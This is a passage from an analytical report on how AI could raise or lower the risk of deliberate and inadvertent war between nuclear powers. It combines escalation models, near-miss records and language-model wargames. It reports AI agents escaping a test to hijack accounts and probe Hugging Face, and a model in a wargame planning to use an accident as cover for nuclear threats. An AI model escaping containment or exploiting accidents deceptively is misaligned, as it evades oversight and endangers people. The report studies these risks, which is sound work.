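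Cyber intrusions could cause false signals even if the intruder has no interest in nuclear weapons. Horowitz notes that when nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, a purely conventional conflict can put the nuclear forces at risk. The victim of an intrusion into a shared system may be unable to tell which forces the intruder was targeting. Barrett and colleagues report that, in a crisis, American warning officers were prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as evidence of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Rendall and colleagues expect AI to improve cyber defence but also to give attackers a potent tool.

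Faked media can create false signals without touching any military system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. If a radar gave a false alarm, a fake video of a missile launch could persuade a frightened cabinet that the alarm was real.

Better warning systems might also encourage governments to take more risks. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, borrows a comparison from the political scientist Robert Jervis: better brakes do not make a game of chicken safer, because the drivers go faster to frighten each other just as much. If leaders who trust their warning systems fly more bombers along a rival's border, some of the benefit of better warning disappears.

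### Reading a signal as an attack

An alarm is more believable when an attack already seemed likely. Suppose a program detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In a calm period, when the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. In a crisis, when the chance is 1 in 100, about 91 per cent are real.

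A commander who believed the alarm in that crisis would be reasoning correctly if the 1 in 100 figure was right. But if the rival has no plan to attack and the crisis comes from a misunderstanding, every alarm is false, however good the program is. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises the related concern that AI throughout the command system could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

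Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest modelling such errors with an *event tree*, which traces what could follow from one initial failure. In their example, an AI system generates false data about a threat. Backup systems may correct it automatically, or human operators may check the original data and find the error. If both safeguards fail, the false data becomes the basis for a recommendation to strike.

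Suppose the software and the operators who check it each miss one error in a hundred. If they fail independently, one error in 10,000 gets past both. But if the operators trust the software and stop checking it, the rate rises towards one in a hundred. Automation bias can therefore undo a large improvement in the software, and counting the people "in the loop" does not show whether this has happened.

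Saltini and Pan propose that states keep the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. The Barrett model's median estimate is 90,000 times higher, although the two figures cover somewhat different failures. Either nuclear forces fall far short of that standard or the model is much too pessimistic, and public evidence is not enough to tell which. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to measure the risk with any confidence.

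Shorter decision times also make a false reading more likely. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Boost-glide weapons, which use AI to help them manoeuvre around sensors, could cut it to less than ten minutes. Horowitz describes the opposite effect, in which software recognises a launch sooner and gives leaders back some of that time.

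### Responding with force

AI could affect *f* by making the decision to respond or by advising the people who make it. AI Frontiers considers it very unlikely that AI will make this decision for nuclear weapons. Political leaders do not willingly give up their most important decisions, and authoritarian leaders are the least willing to do so. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none for nuclear decision-making.

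Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power would hold back from automation. A weaker state losing ground might find it attractive, and the Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, Perimeter. Horowitz relates that, by most accounts, Perimeter would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Rendall and colleagues also allow that decisions could become more rational if handed to AI. For the United States and China, a forecaster can reasonably give much less weight to machine-ordered nuclear launches than to bad AI advice to human leaders.

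AI advice can be dangerous even if a person always makes the final decision. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* notes that opaque recommendations from a decision-support system can bias leaders towards acting. Such a system could also make leaders less likely to act, if it prompted them to consider an innocent explanation that they would have missed under pressure.

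Johnson wrote a fictional account of how two such advisers might interact. At 06:30 one day in 2030, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. An American program classifies Chinese military movements as a serious threat and recommends a show of force, so Washington sends an uncrewed bomber over the Taiwan Strait. A Chinese program detects a rise in American military communications and recommends a limited conventional strike, which Beijing authorises at 07:50. Five minutes later, the American program recommends a limited nuclear response.

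Johnson offers the story as an illustration, not a prediction, and it is not evidence of how likely such a war is. But it shows a weakness in simple models like that of Barrett and colleagues, which treats false alarms as independent events. In Johnson's scenario, each side's response to a warning causes the other side's next warning.

AI could also make leaders respond sooner by threatening their *second-strike capability*, the forces that would survive an attack and allow them to retaliate. Horowitz describes how drones and undersea sensors might track mobile launchers and missile submarines closely enough to make their owner afraid of losing them. Like Fearon, he doubts that such tracking would make a disarming strike practical, partly because watching the oceans would take a huge number of sensors. Uncrewed submarines or bombers that could stay out for months might make a small nuclear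 force harder to destroy, although no crew could step in if something went wrong.

### Containing the exchange

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a similar chain to study how smaller wars might draw in the great powers. They multiply the rate of such wars by the chance that great powers join opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that efforts to de-escalate fail. None of the dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

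Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to successful containment. Leaders could communicate reliably and had hours to decide, and the distance between a great power and its local allies left room to back down. They think AI is somewhat likely to weaken containment, because disinformation makes it harder for governments to communicate and events may move faster than diplomacy. But they say AI tools for communication and early warning could cancel or reverse this effect if governments deploy them in time. They are more confident about the direction of the overall change than about its size, which may be small.

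The Cold War record does not prove their explanation. A product of several probabilities is near zero if any one of them is tiny, so the pressure to escalate may have been weaker than they think. This affects the forecast, because if containment failed only one time in a hundred, AI could make failure many times more likely, but if it failed half the time, as in the invented example, AI could at most double the failure rate.

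### Trust in military AI over time

The same program can raise or lower the risk depending on how much people trust it. Horowitz divides the life of a new technology into three periods. The first is the period of hype, when automation bias is most likely and a warning program is most dangerous. In 2003, for instance, American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft after their crews trusted the system's identification of targets too much.

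Disappointment then produces a *trust gap*, in which the technology is better than its users believe. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though better ones were available. Officers in a warning centre might ignore a program that could have shown them in time that an alarm was false. As users gain experience, their trust eventually comes to match the technology's quality.

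If AI doubles the example's yearly risk to 0.4 per cent for three years, has no net effect for four, and then halves the risk to 0.1 per cent for three, the ten-year total is about 2.3 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent without AI. The totals are similar, but more than half of the risk with AI comes in the first three years.

Real systems may not follow this sequence. Horowitz calls the model notional, and notes that some technologies are never hyped and that early accidents can lead an organisation to abandon a technology. A small trust gap could be useful in missile warning if it keeps officers checking a program that is usually right. There is also too little experience of AI in nuclear forces to estimate when each period would begin or end.

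Horowitz also expects states to differ in how much risk they take. A government confident that its nuclear forces would survive an attack has little reason to give dangerous tasks to unreliable software, but one that fears losing them may accept a higher chance of error in return for speed. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted to do this. Forecasters should therefore estimate the chain separately for each side. If one state's AI surveillance makes a rival less confident that its nuclear forces would survive, the rival may also automate more of its own response.

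### Reworking the example

If better detection halved both the number of serious signals and the chance that commanders believe one, the invented risk of 0.2 per cent a year would fall to 0.05 per cent. If faster weapons instead left less time to decide, so that *r* doubled and *f* rose from 0.1 to 0.15, the risk would triple to 0.6 per cent.

| Case | s | r | f | u | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
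| Original example | 2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Better detection | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| Less decision time | 2 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Both changes | 1 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15% |
| Both changes, with officers who trust the program too much | 1 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3% |

With both changes, the risk is slightly lower than before, but overconfidence in the new program is enough to raise it above the original level. Doubling *r* may understate the effect of having less time to decide, since cutting the decision time from 16 to 8 minutes in the Barrett formula made unresolved alarms ten times as common.

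The starting figure is at least as uncertain as the effect of AI. If each of the first three values could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the starting figure of 0.2 per cent could plausibly be from about 0.03 to 1.3 per cent. A forecaster should therefore state the effect of AI as a multiple of the risk without it, and publish both the multiple and that risk. Someone who prefers to start from the Barrett median of 0.9 per cent can then apply the same threefold increase for lost decision time and get 2.7 per cent.

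## Base rates and evidence for inadvertent escalation

The invented values in the escalation chain are hard to replace with real ones because of an old dispute about accidental war. Some historians and political scientists think wars almost never start by accident, while others point to the many occasions when one might have.

### Do wars start by accident?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey examined the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth in *The Causes of War*, and found it hard to call any of them accidental. He thought leaders went to war because they were optimistic about what they would gain. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, apply his conclusion to China and Taiwan. They think a collision at sea might give Beijing a pretext, but Beijing would fight only if it had already decided that the time was right. They cite the mistaken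 American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 spy plane. They see no serious possibility that either incident would have led to war, though people died in both.

They also doubt that a rogue officer could start a war. Blainey cites a rare modern example, the Japanese army's seizure of the Manchurian city of Mukden in 1931 without Tokyo's permission, and China has one of the most centralised command systems in the world.

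Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, makes the milder claim that truly inadvertent wars are rare because leaders usually hold back when the stakes are high. The United States did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down one of its spy planes during the Cuban missile crisis. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers without starting a war between the United States and Iran, and Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel that April did not start a full-scale war either. Israel and Iran did go to war in June 2025, but only after Israel had decided to attack Iran's nuclear programme, which fits the sceptics' view quite well. Mueller is also a sceptic, since he assumes that wars do not start by accident.

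The political scientist Dan Reiter provided a partial base rate in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). Of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he counted only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War.

Other writers take the danger more seriously. According to CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), a longer extract from Lin-Greenberg's article, inadvertent escalation could happen if military systems fail, if military moves create momentum that leaders cannot stop, or if leaders mistake a rival's limited action for a threat to their country's existence.

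In Quillen's *Interview with Dr. Joel Wuthnow*, Wuthnow, who studies the Chinese military at the US National Defense University, said a "war of chance" over Taiwan was more likely than a war of choice. Invading would be extremely damaging and risky for China's leaders, and he does not think they have decided to do it. Chinese and Taiwanese forces operate close together in large numbers, and neither government trusts the other's intentions. If an accident led Washington to mobilise, Beijing might believe an attack was coming and strike first. Wuthnow considers the EP-3 collision a very dangerous moment that took weeks of diplomacy to resolve.

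In both accounts, China deliberately takes risks near Taiwan. Pottinger and Turpin think it can do so because it knows an accident will not cause a war, whereas Wuthnow thinks taking these risks sends an effective message only because disaster is possible. In the escalation chain, they disagree about *f*, the chance that leaders respond with force, and *u*, the chance that nobody contains the fighting. The EP-3 case cannot settle this because such incidents would usually end peacefully under either account. It also happened outside a crisis, when China was much weaker than it is now.

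Much of the wider dispute comes from different meanings of "accidental". Blainey was looking for wars that nobody chose. The inadvertent pathway also includes chosen wars that result from a false alarm or a misjudged threshold, such as China's entry into the Korean War. The sceptics are probably right that governments hardly ever lose control of the decision to fight, but that does not show how often they make it using false information.

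Reiter's three preemptive wars give a rough base rate for inadvertent war. Korea is inadvertent on the usual reading, while the First World War and the Six-Day War are inadvertent only on disputed readings. That is one to three cases in 165 years, or 0.6 to 1.8 per cent a year for the whole world. The true rate could be higher, because Reiter did not count wars that began with an accident or a misread move but involved no preemption. The rate for any one pair of states would be much lower.

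### What near misses can show

Near misses provide more cases than wars do. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false warnings in American nuclear forces, describes one from the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal to take off instead. Pilots there were starting to move their nuclear-armed interceptors when an officer drove towards them, flashing his headlights to stop them.

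Sagan argued that alarms and backup systems can cause accidents because they make the organisation more complicated. At Volk Field, for example, an alarm meant to protect nuclear weapons from saboteurs nearly caused aircraft carrying them to take off.

*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a Chatham House report by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, lists 13 cases since 1962 in which states came close to using nuclear weapons. The data behind the Barrett model showed that alarms from a single type of sensor are far more common, so the number of near misses depends on how far an incident must progress to be counted.

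A record of many false alarms and no war could come from a safe system whose safeguards caught each one, or from a dangerous system that was lucky. The 13 near misses in the 52 years from 1962 to 2013 average one every four years, but the estimated risk of war also depends on the assumed chance that a near miss leads to war.

| Assumed chance that a near miss becomes a war | Chance of no war in 13 near misses | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
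|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.025% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 88% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 40% |

The record is evidence against the last row, which would produce a run of 13 peaceful endings only about one time in twenty. It is much less useful for distinguishing among the other rows. A peaceful record is only about four times as likely if the chance that a near miss leads to war is 0.1 per cent than if it is 10 per cent, yet the yearly risks differ by a factor of a hundred. Laplace's rule would put the chance at 1 in 15, but only because it starts by assuming that half of all near misses lead to war.

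The 13 cases are not independent, either. Several come from the Cuban missile crisis, when the same tension and high alert affected them all. A forecaster who treats all 13 cases as separate tests of the system will be too confident in the result.

How reassuring an incident is depends on what stopped it. If a second sensor contradicted the first, the system worked as its designers intended and would probably work again. An incident stopped by a man in a car with his headlights on is less reassuring. Petrov's case in 1983 falls in between. He doubted the warning partly because a real American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. That was good reasoning, but another officer might have reported an attack anyway.

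Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, adds that the nuclear record may suffer from survivorship bias, since we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use. This bias matters most for an all-out war that would leave few people to study it. People would certainly have remembered the use of one or two nuclear weapons, or a conventional war between nuclear powers that started from a false alarm, so the absence of such events is evidence of some safety.

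### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the near-miss record predates machine learning, so researchers have looked for AI's effect in simulations. In an early test, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models govern imaginary countries. In each game, according to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a single model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each game began in peace, with an invasion, or with a cyberattack.

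All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, escalated early, sometimes suddenly. The worst was a base version of GPT-4, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Violent or nuclear escalation was rare.

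Lamparth and colleagues (2024) ran a crisis game between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, then had language models simulate the players' teams. The game had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed. This comparison is valuable because most other tests cannot show whether a model escalates more than the official it might advise. The models in both 2024 studies are long out of date.

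Elbaum and Panter examined how much of the escalation came from the way researchers set up the models. They repeated the peacetime version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and gave each country a score that was higher the more it escalated. They then changed the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are, or added fewer than 50 words to its instructions.

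| Setting | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature, original instructions | 6.37 | |
| Short summary of research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | −8% |
| Instruction to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Lowest temperature | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear action in any of its ten runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result shows that careful users could reduce the problem, but it comes from one model, and countries still became more aggressive as the games went on. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, so a model that recommended restraint every time would get an excellent score, even if a real attack was under way.

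Payne's simulation comes closest to the inadvertent pathway because it included accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. That player knew the change was an accident, but the opponent saw only the resulting action.

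At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Players could not tell their opponents' accidents from deliberate moves, and they sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. After one such accident, Claude reasoned that its opponent might see the move as part of a plan, and that this would provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats.

The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, either a final nuclear warning or an expanded nuclear campaign, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. A coder would label those two wars "risked", because GPT-5.2 had already knowingly escalated so far. The frequency of these wars can't be used to estimate the risk from real armed forces, since Payne set the accident rate and made every accident escalatory.

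The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games and never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war, its median highest step was 900 in those games and 175 in open-ended ones. Payne cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's, because the two changed together. He also describes the games as deliberately artificial, with fictional states and rules for winning. A model that escalated to win a game might give different advice to a general who asked how to avoid a war.

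Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Scale AI, asked AI models for advice more directly. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crisis escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose from fixed answers on behalf of real countries. Each model answered every version of each scenario five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

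In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but chose to threaten nuclear force in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. These rates are much lower than Payne's, partly because they count answers instead of games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as the games' rules for winning and the way each side's moves provoked the other.

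Inconsistency may matter more than the average level of aggression. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others, so two officers who asked the same question could get conflicting advice. Jensen and colleagues did not test human experts on these scenarios, so their study doesn't show whether people would agree more often.

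The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference could reflect the countries' actual policies. Whatever its cause, the difference is another reason to estimate the chain separately for each state.

For false alarms, the main weakness of this test is that the fixed answers did not include asking for more information, which a good adviser would often recommend when a warning looked doubtful.

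Two other experiments are less relevant. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked GPT-4o mini 64,000 times whether to order an invasion in scenarios based on recent wars. High domestic support and a good chance of victory each raised the model's willingness to invade by more than 20 points out of 100, while a closing window of opportunity made little difference in most scenarios. The scenarios contain no false signal to misread, so the results are more relevant to deliberate war. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that letting model players communicate reduced conflict by 22.5 points, which is consistent with the idea that communication helps contain a crisis. The paper also warns that such experiments cannot replace history or studies of people.

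Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the games do not directly show what those states would do. But Jensen and colleagues worry that models could still shape the assessments and options that reach leaders, even if leaders make the final decision themselves.

To turn a wargame result into a change in *r* or *f*, a forecaster would need to know how often staff consult a model during a crisis, how often they follow its advice, and how that advice differs from what staff would have recommended without it. Lamparth and colleagues give some evidence on the last point, but none of these studies measures the first two.

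### Experiments with people

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) tested whether people defer to AI. In the 2024 study, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more.

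This supports Horowitz's idea of an early period of hype, but the participants were members of the public answering a survey. Trained officers might check a warning more carefully, or they might trust a system more after watching it work well for two years, as the officers in the exercise case did. The experiment is therefore better evidence that *r* depends on experience than it is of the size of that effect in a command centre.

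In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals through similar crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and checked the results with a survey experiment. Players who lost a drone responded with more restraint. Donald Trump similarly called off a planned strike after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, saying that the likely deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

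Drones could therefore lower *f*. But governments may send drones on missions they would consider too risky for a crew, which would raise *s*, the number of incidents. If drones halved the chance of retaliation but tripled the number of incidents, the overall risk would rise by half.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports two games, held in early 2023, that tested a different question. All 29 players had at least ten years of experience in national security. They represented a nuclear-armed state defending an ally against a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers had secretly fixed the rival's moves so that the crisis would get worse in each of three rounds. Only one of the two groups of players knew how far the rival had integrated AI into its armed forces.

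The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the last round, after large conventional attacks, the players who did not know about the rival's AI chose stronger conventional responses, hoping the added force would make up for what they did not know and end the fighting. Some players also worried that attacking the rival's communications would leave its algorithms working from old data and giving worse advice.

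CSIS takes the result as evidence against the view that AI inherently makes crises more dangerous, but the games can't support that inference. With only about 15 players in each group, they would usually fail to detect an effect smaller than about one standard deviation. Both groups also faced a rival with AI, so the games could not compare a crisis with AI to one without it. The difference in conventional responses deserves more attention, because uncertainty about a rival's AI could raise *f* even if the AI works perfectly.

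CSIS also suggests that an algorithm trained on past events would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. That might be true of an algorithm trained only on real history, but developers have to train nuclear warning systems partly on simulated attacks. If attacks are more common in the simulations than in reality, the system could overestimate how likely an attack is.

### An attack that nobody ordered

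In July 2026 AI agents carried out a cyberattack that no person had ordered. Hugging Face, a platform developers use to share AI models, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company did not yet know which model was behind the attack and had reported it to law enforcement. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* records that OpenAI published its own account on 21 July, explaining that the agents were its own and had broken out of a test.

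For those five days the public did not know who was responsible. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that the agents had started much earlier, hijacking user accounts and searching the site for weaknesses as early as May.

An attack like this could look like the work of a hostile state, but no government appears to have treated it that way. Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026) reported on 23 July that the White House was monitoring the incident. OpenAI had come forward by then. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) discussed two Chinese reports, which covered the security of AI agents and a Chinese model's role in the investigation. Neither topic involved blaming a foreign government.

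The calm response is only weak evidence about what would happen in a military crisis. The victim was a private company, the attack came in peacetime, and the owner of the agents admitted responsibility. If similar agents had entered a military command network during a confrontation over Taiwan, leaders might have had minutes or hours, rather than five days, to decide who was responsible. A government testing a secret cyber weapon might also be slower to admit responsibility than OpenAI was.

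Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that AI also helped Hugging Face detect and reconstruct the intrusion. But safeguards on the first models the company tried blocked the analysis because it involved malicious software, so the company had to use another model, GLM. AI might therefore lengthen or shorten *y*, the time needed to resolve a warning in the false-alarm model, depending on whether investigators have prepared suitable tools in advance.

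If the victim of such an intrusion blamed the wrong government and war resulted, that war would belong to the inadvertent pathway. One known case is too few to estimate how often such intrusions will happen, but a forecaster can no longer treat them as hypothetical when setting *s*.

### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence for the chain comes from real incidents in which officials had to decide what to do. Experiments with professionals come next, followed by surveys of the public. The Hugging Face case is real but covers only one link. The language-model games rank last because they leave out the people who would receive the advice.

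| Rank | Evidence | Link it informs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near-miss records | *s*, and to some extent *r* | Incomplete, and mostly from before modern AI |
| 2 | Reiter's count and cases of restraint after incidents | *f* and *u* together | Few wars, and disputes over how to code them |
| 3 | Lin-Greenberg's drone games | *f* | Does not measure how many more incidents drones cause |
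| 4 | CSIS's games | *f* | Only 29 players, and no crisis without AI |
| 5 | Horowitz and Kahn's experiment | *r* | Members of the public, not warning officers |
| 6 | The Hugging Face intrusion | *s*, and the time needed to resolve a warning | One case, in peacetime |
| 7 | Language-model wargames | The advice behind *r* and *f* | No measure of whether leaders would follow it |

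## Adding the two pathways into one probability

Once a forecaster has a hazard for each pathway, she can combine them with a method from medical statistics. A cancer patient may die of a heart attack first, so statisticians treat the two causes of death as *competing risks*. The two pathways to war between Norland and Estmark are also competing risks if the forecast concerns their first war, because the counting rule assigns that war only one main cause.

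### The formula

The forecaster adds up the hazards of all the causes in each year, then adds up the years. If the result is *H*, the probability of a war during the period is

P(war) = 1 − e^(−H)

*Statistical models versus machine learning for competing risks* gives the same rule for patients, using the chance that nothing has happened yet, e^(−H), where H is the total hazard accumulated so far. The chance of getting through one year with a total hazard of *h* is e^(−h). The chance of getting through ten years is the product of ten such terms, and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents.

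In the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − h)^T, *h* is the probability of a war in a given year, whereas in the new one it is a rate, the average number of wars per year. Baum and colleagues show that the difference is small when wars are rare. A rate of 0.1 a year gives a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one war in a year, rather than 10 per cent, because some years would contain more than one. A rate of 0.01 gives almost exactly 1 per cent.

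### A ten-year example

The figures in this example are illustrative. In the first eight of the ten years, the hazard of deliberate war between Norland and Estmark is 0.05 per cent. In the last two years, one of them seems close to a decisive lead in AI, and the hazard rises to 1 per cent. The hazard of inadvertent war is 0.2 per cent throughout, which is the starting value from the escalation chain. The hazard of war over something else, such as a border or an ally, is 0.3 per cent.

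| Cause | Calculation | Points added to H | Probability that it causes the first war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate pathway | 8 × 0.05 + 2 × 1 | 2.4 | 2.3% |
| Inadvertent pathway | 10 × 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.9% |
| Something else | 10 × 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.9% |
| Total | | 7.4 | 7.1% |

*H* is 7.4 points, or 0.074, so the probability of war is 1 − e^(−0.074), about 7.1 per cent. The two pathways account for 4.2 of the 7.4 points. A forecaster who cares only about AI still has to include the third class in the sum, because a war over a border could come first.

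The example assumes that the two dangerous years will occur, and they contribute about 40 per cent of *H*. Without them, the deliberate pathway would add only 0.5 points and the total probability would be about 5.4 per cent. A forecaster who thinks there is an even chance that either state gets close to a decisive lead within the decade should average the two totals, which gives about 6.2 per cent.

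Calculating a ten-year probability for each cause separately and adding the results overstates the total, because it counts some decades twice, once for the war that happened and once for a war that would have happened later. *Comparative Review of Modern Competing Risk Methods in High-dimensional Settings* (2025) warns against this method because the probability of any one cause depends on the hazards of all the others. The error is small here, where the three separate probabilities add up to 7.3 per cent instead of 7.1. If every hazard were ten times higher, they would add up to 65 per cent instead of 52.

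To divide the total among the causes, the forecaster can multiply it by each cause's share of *H*. The deliberate share is 2.4/7.4, or 32 per cent, so deliberate war accounts for 2.3 of the 7.1 percentage points. This shortcut is exact only if the hazards stay in the same proportion every year. In this example they don't, but the results are still correct to one decimal place.

### Where mixed cases go

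The 1 per cent hazard in the dangerous years can itself be a product. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance each year that one state strikes the other's AI programme, and a 25 per cent chance that a strike becomes a war:

0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01

Baum and colleagues add two such products to get their total rate of nuclear war, one for threats that provoke a first strike and one for false beliefs about an attack.

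A limited strike that grows into a war the attacker did not want is already part of the 25 per cent, so it belongs in the deliberate row. The forecaster can split that figure to separate these mixed cases from intended wars. If 5 strikes in 100 lead to a full war that the attacker intended and 20 lead to one it did not, then 0.4 of the 2 points from the dangerous years come from intended wars and 1.6 from mixed cases. Someone who also entered those 1.6 points in the inadvertent row, because nobody wanted the larger war, would count the same risk twice and raise the total from 7.1 to 8.6 per cent.

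Splitting the hazard also shows how much more likely a strike is than a war. Over the two dangerous years, the chance of at least one strike is nearly 8 per cent. Three in four strikes end without war, but a first strike makes further ones more likely. If the deliberate hazard rose to 5 per cent for the year after such a strike, and that year fell within the forecast period, the total would rise by another 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

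### Shared causes

The total hazard in any year is the sum of the hazards of each kind of first war, whether or not their causes are independent. But shared causes, such as a quarrel that could lead to any of these wars, make it harder for the forecaster to use the right hazard for each year.

General hostility is the most important shared cause. Baum and colleagues point out that high tension raises all four terms in their model, because it produces more threats and more false alarms and makes leaders more likely to act on either. If tension doubled all four terms, the rate of each kind of war would quadruple.

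The example keeps the inadvertent hazard at 0.2 per cent even in the two years when one government is thinking about bombing the other. If that hazard also rose fourfold in those years, to 0.8 per cent, the total would be 8.2 per cent instead of 7.1 per cent.

Leaders' character is another shared cause. Baum and colleagues suggest that a state's threshold for using nuclear weapons tends to be lower under a hawkish president. Such a president might also be more willing to attack a rival's data centres and quicker to believe a warning. Fast progress in AI could also affect both pathways, by making leaders fear a shift in power and by leading armed forces to adopt software before testing it properly.

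The forecaster often does not know how hostile the coming decade will be. Suppose half of the possible decades are tense, with an *H* of 0.14, and half are calm, with an *H* of 0.008. The average *H* is still 0.074.

| | Tense decade | Calm decade | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.14 | 0.008 | 0.074 |
| Deliberate war | 4.2% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Inadvertent war | 3.5% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| War over something else | 5.3% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
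| Any war | 13.1% | 0.8% | 6.9% |

The total probability of war falls only from 7.1 to 6.9 per cent. It falls because some of the extra hazard in a tense decade comes after a war has already started, when it can no longer affect whether one occurs. With hazards ten times higher, the total would fall from 52 to 42 per cent. The split among causes assumes that tension raises every hazard in the same proportion.

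Although the total probability hardly changes, both pathways are now more likely in the same decades, so news about one should also change the forecaster's estimate of the other. Suppose leaders begin to describe a rival's AI as a threat to national survival, and such language is four times as common in tense decades as in calm ones. The probability that this is a tense decade rises from 50 to 80 per cent, which raises the probability of war from 6.9 to 10.6 per cent. The probability of inadvertent war rises by about half, from 1.9 to 2.9 per cent, even though the news was not about radars or false alarms.

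Shared causes also affect the range around an estimate. A forecaster who has underestimated hostility will be too low on both pathways, so the two errors will not cancel. If hostility is the main thing she is unsure about, she should add the two low estimates to get the low end of the range for the sum, and the two high estimates to get the high end.

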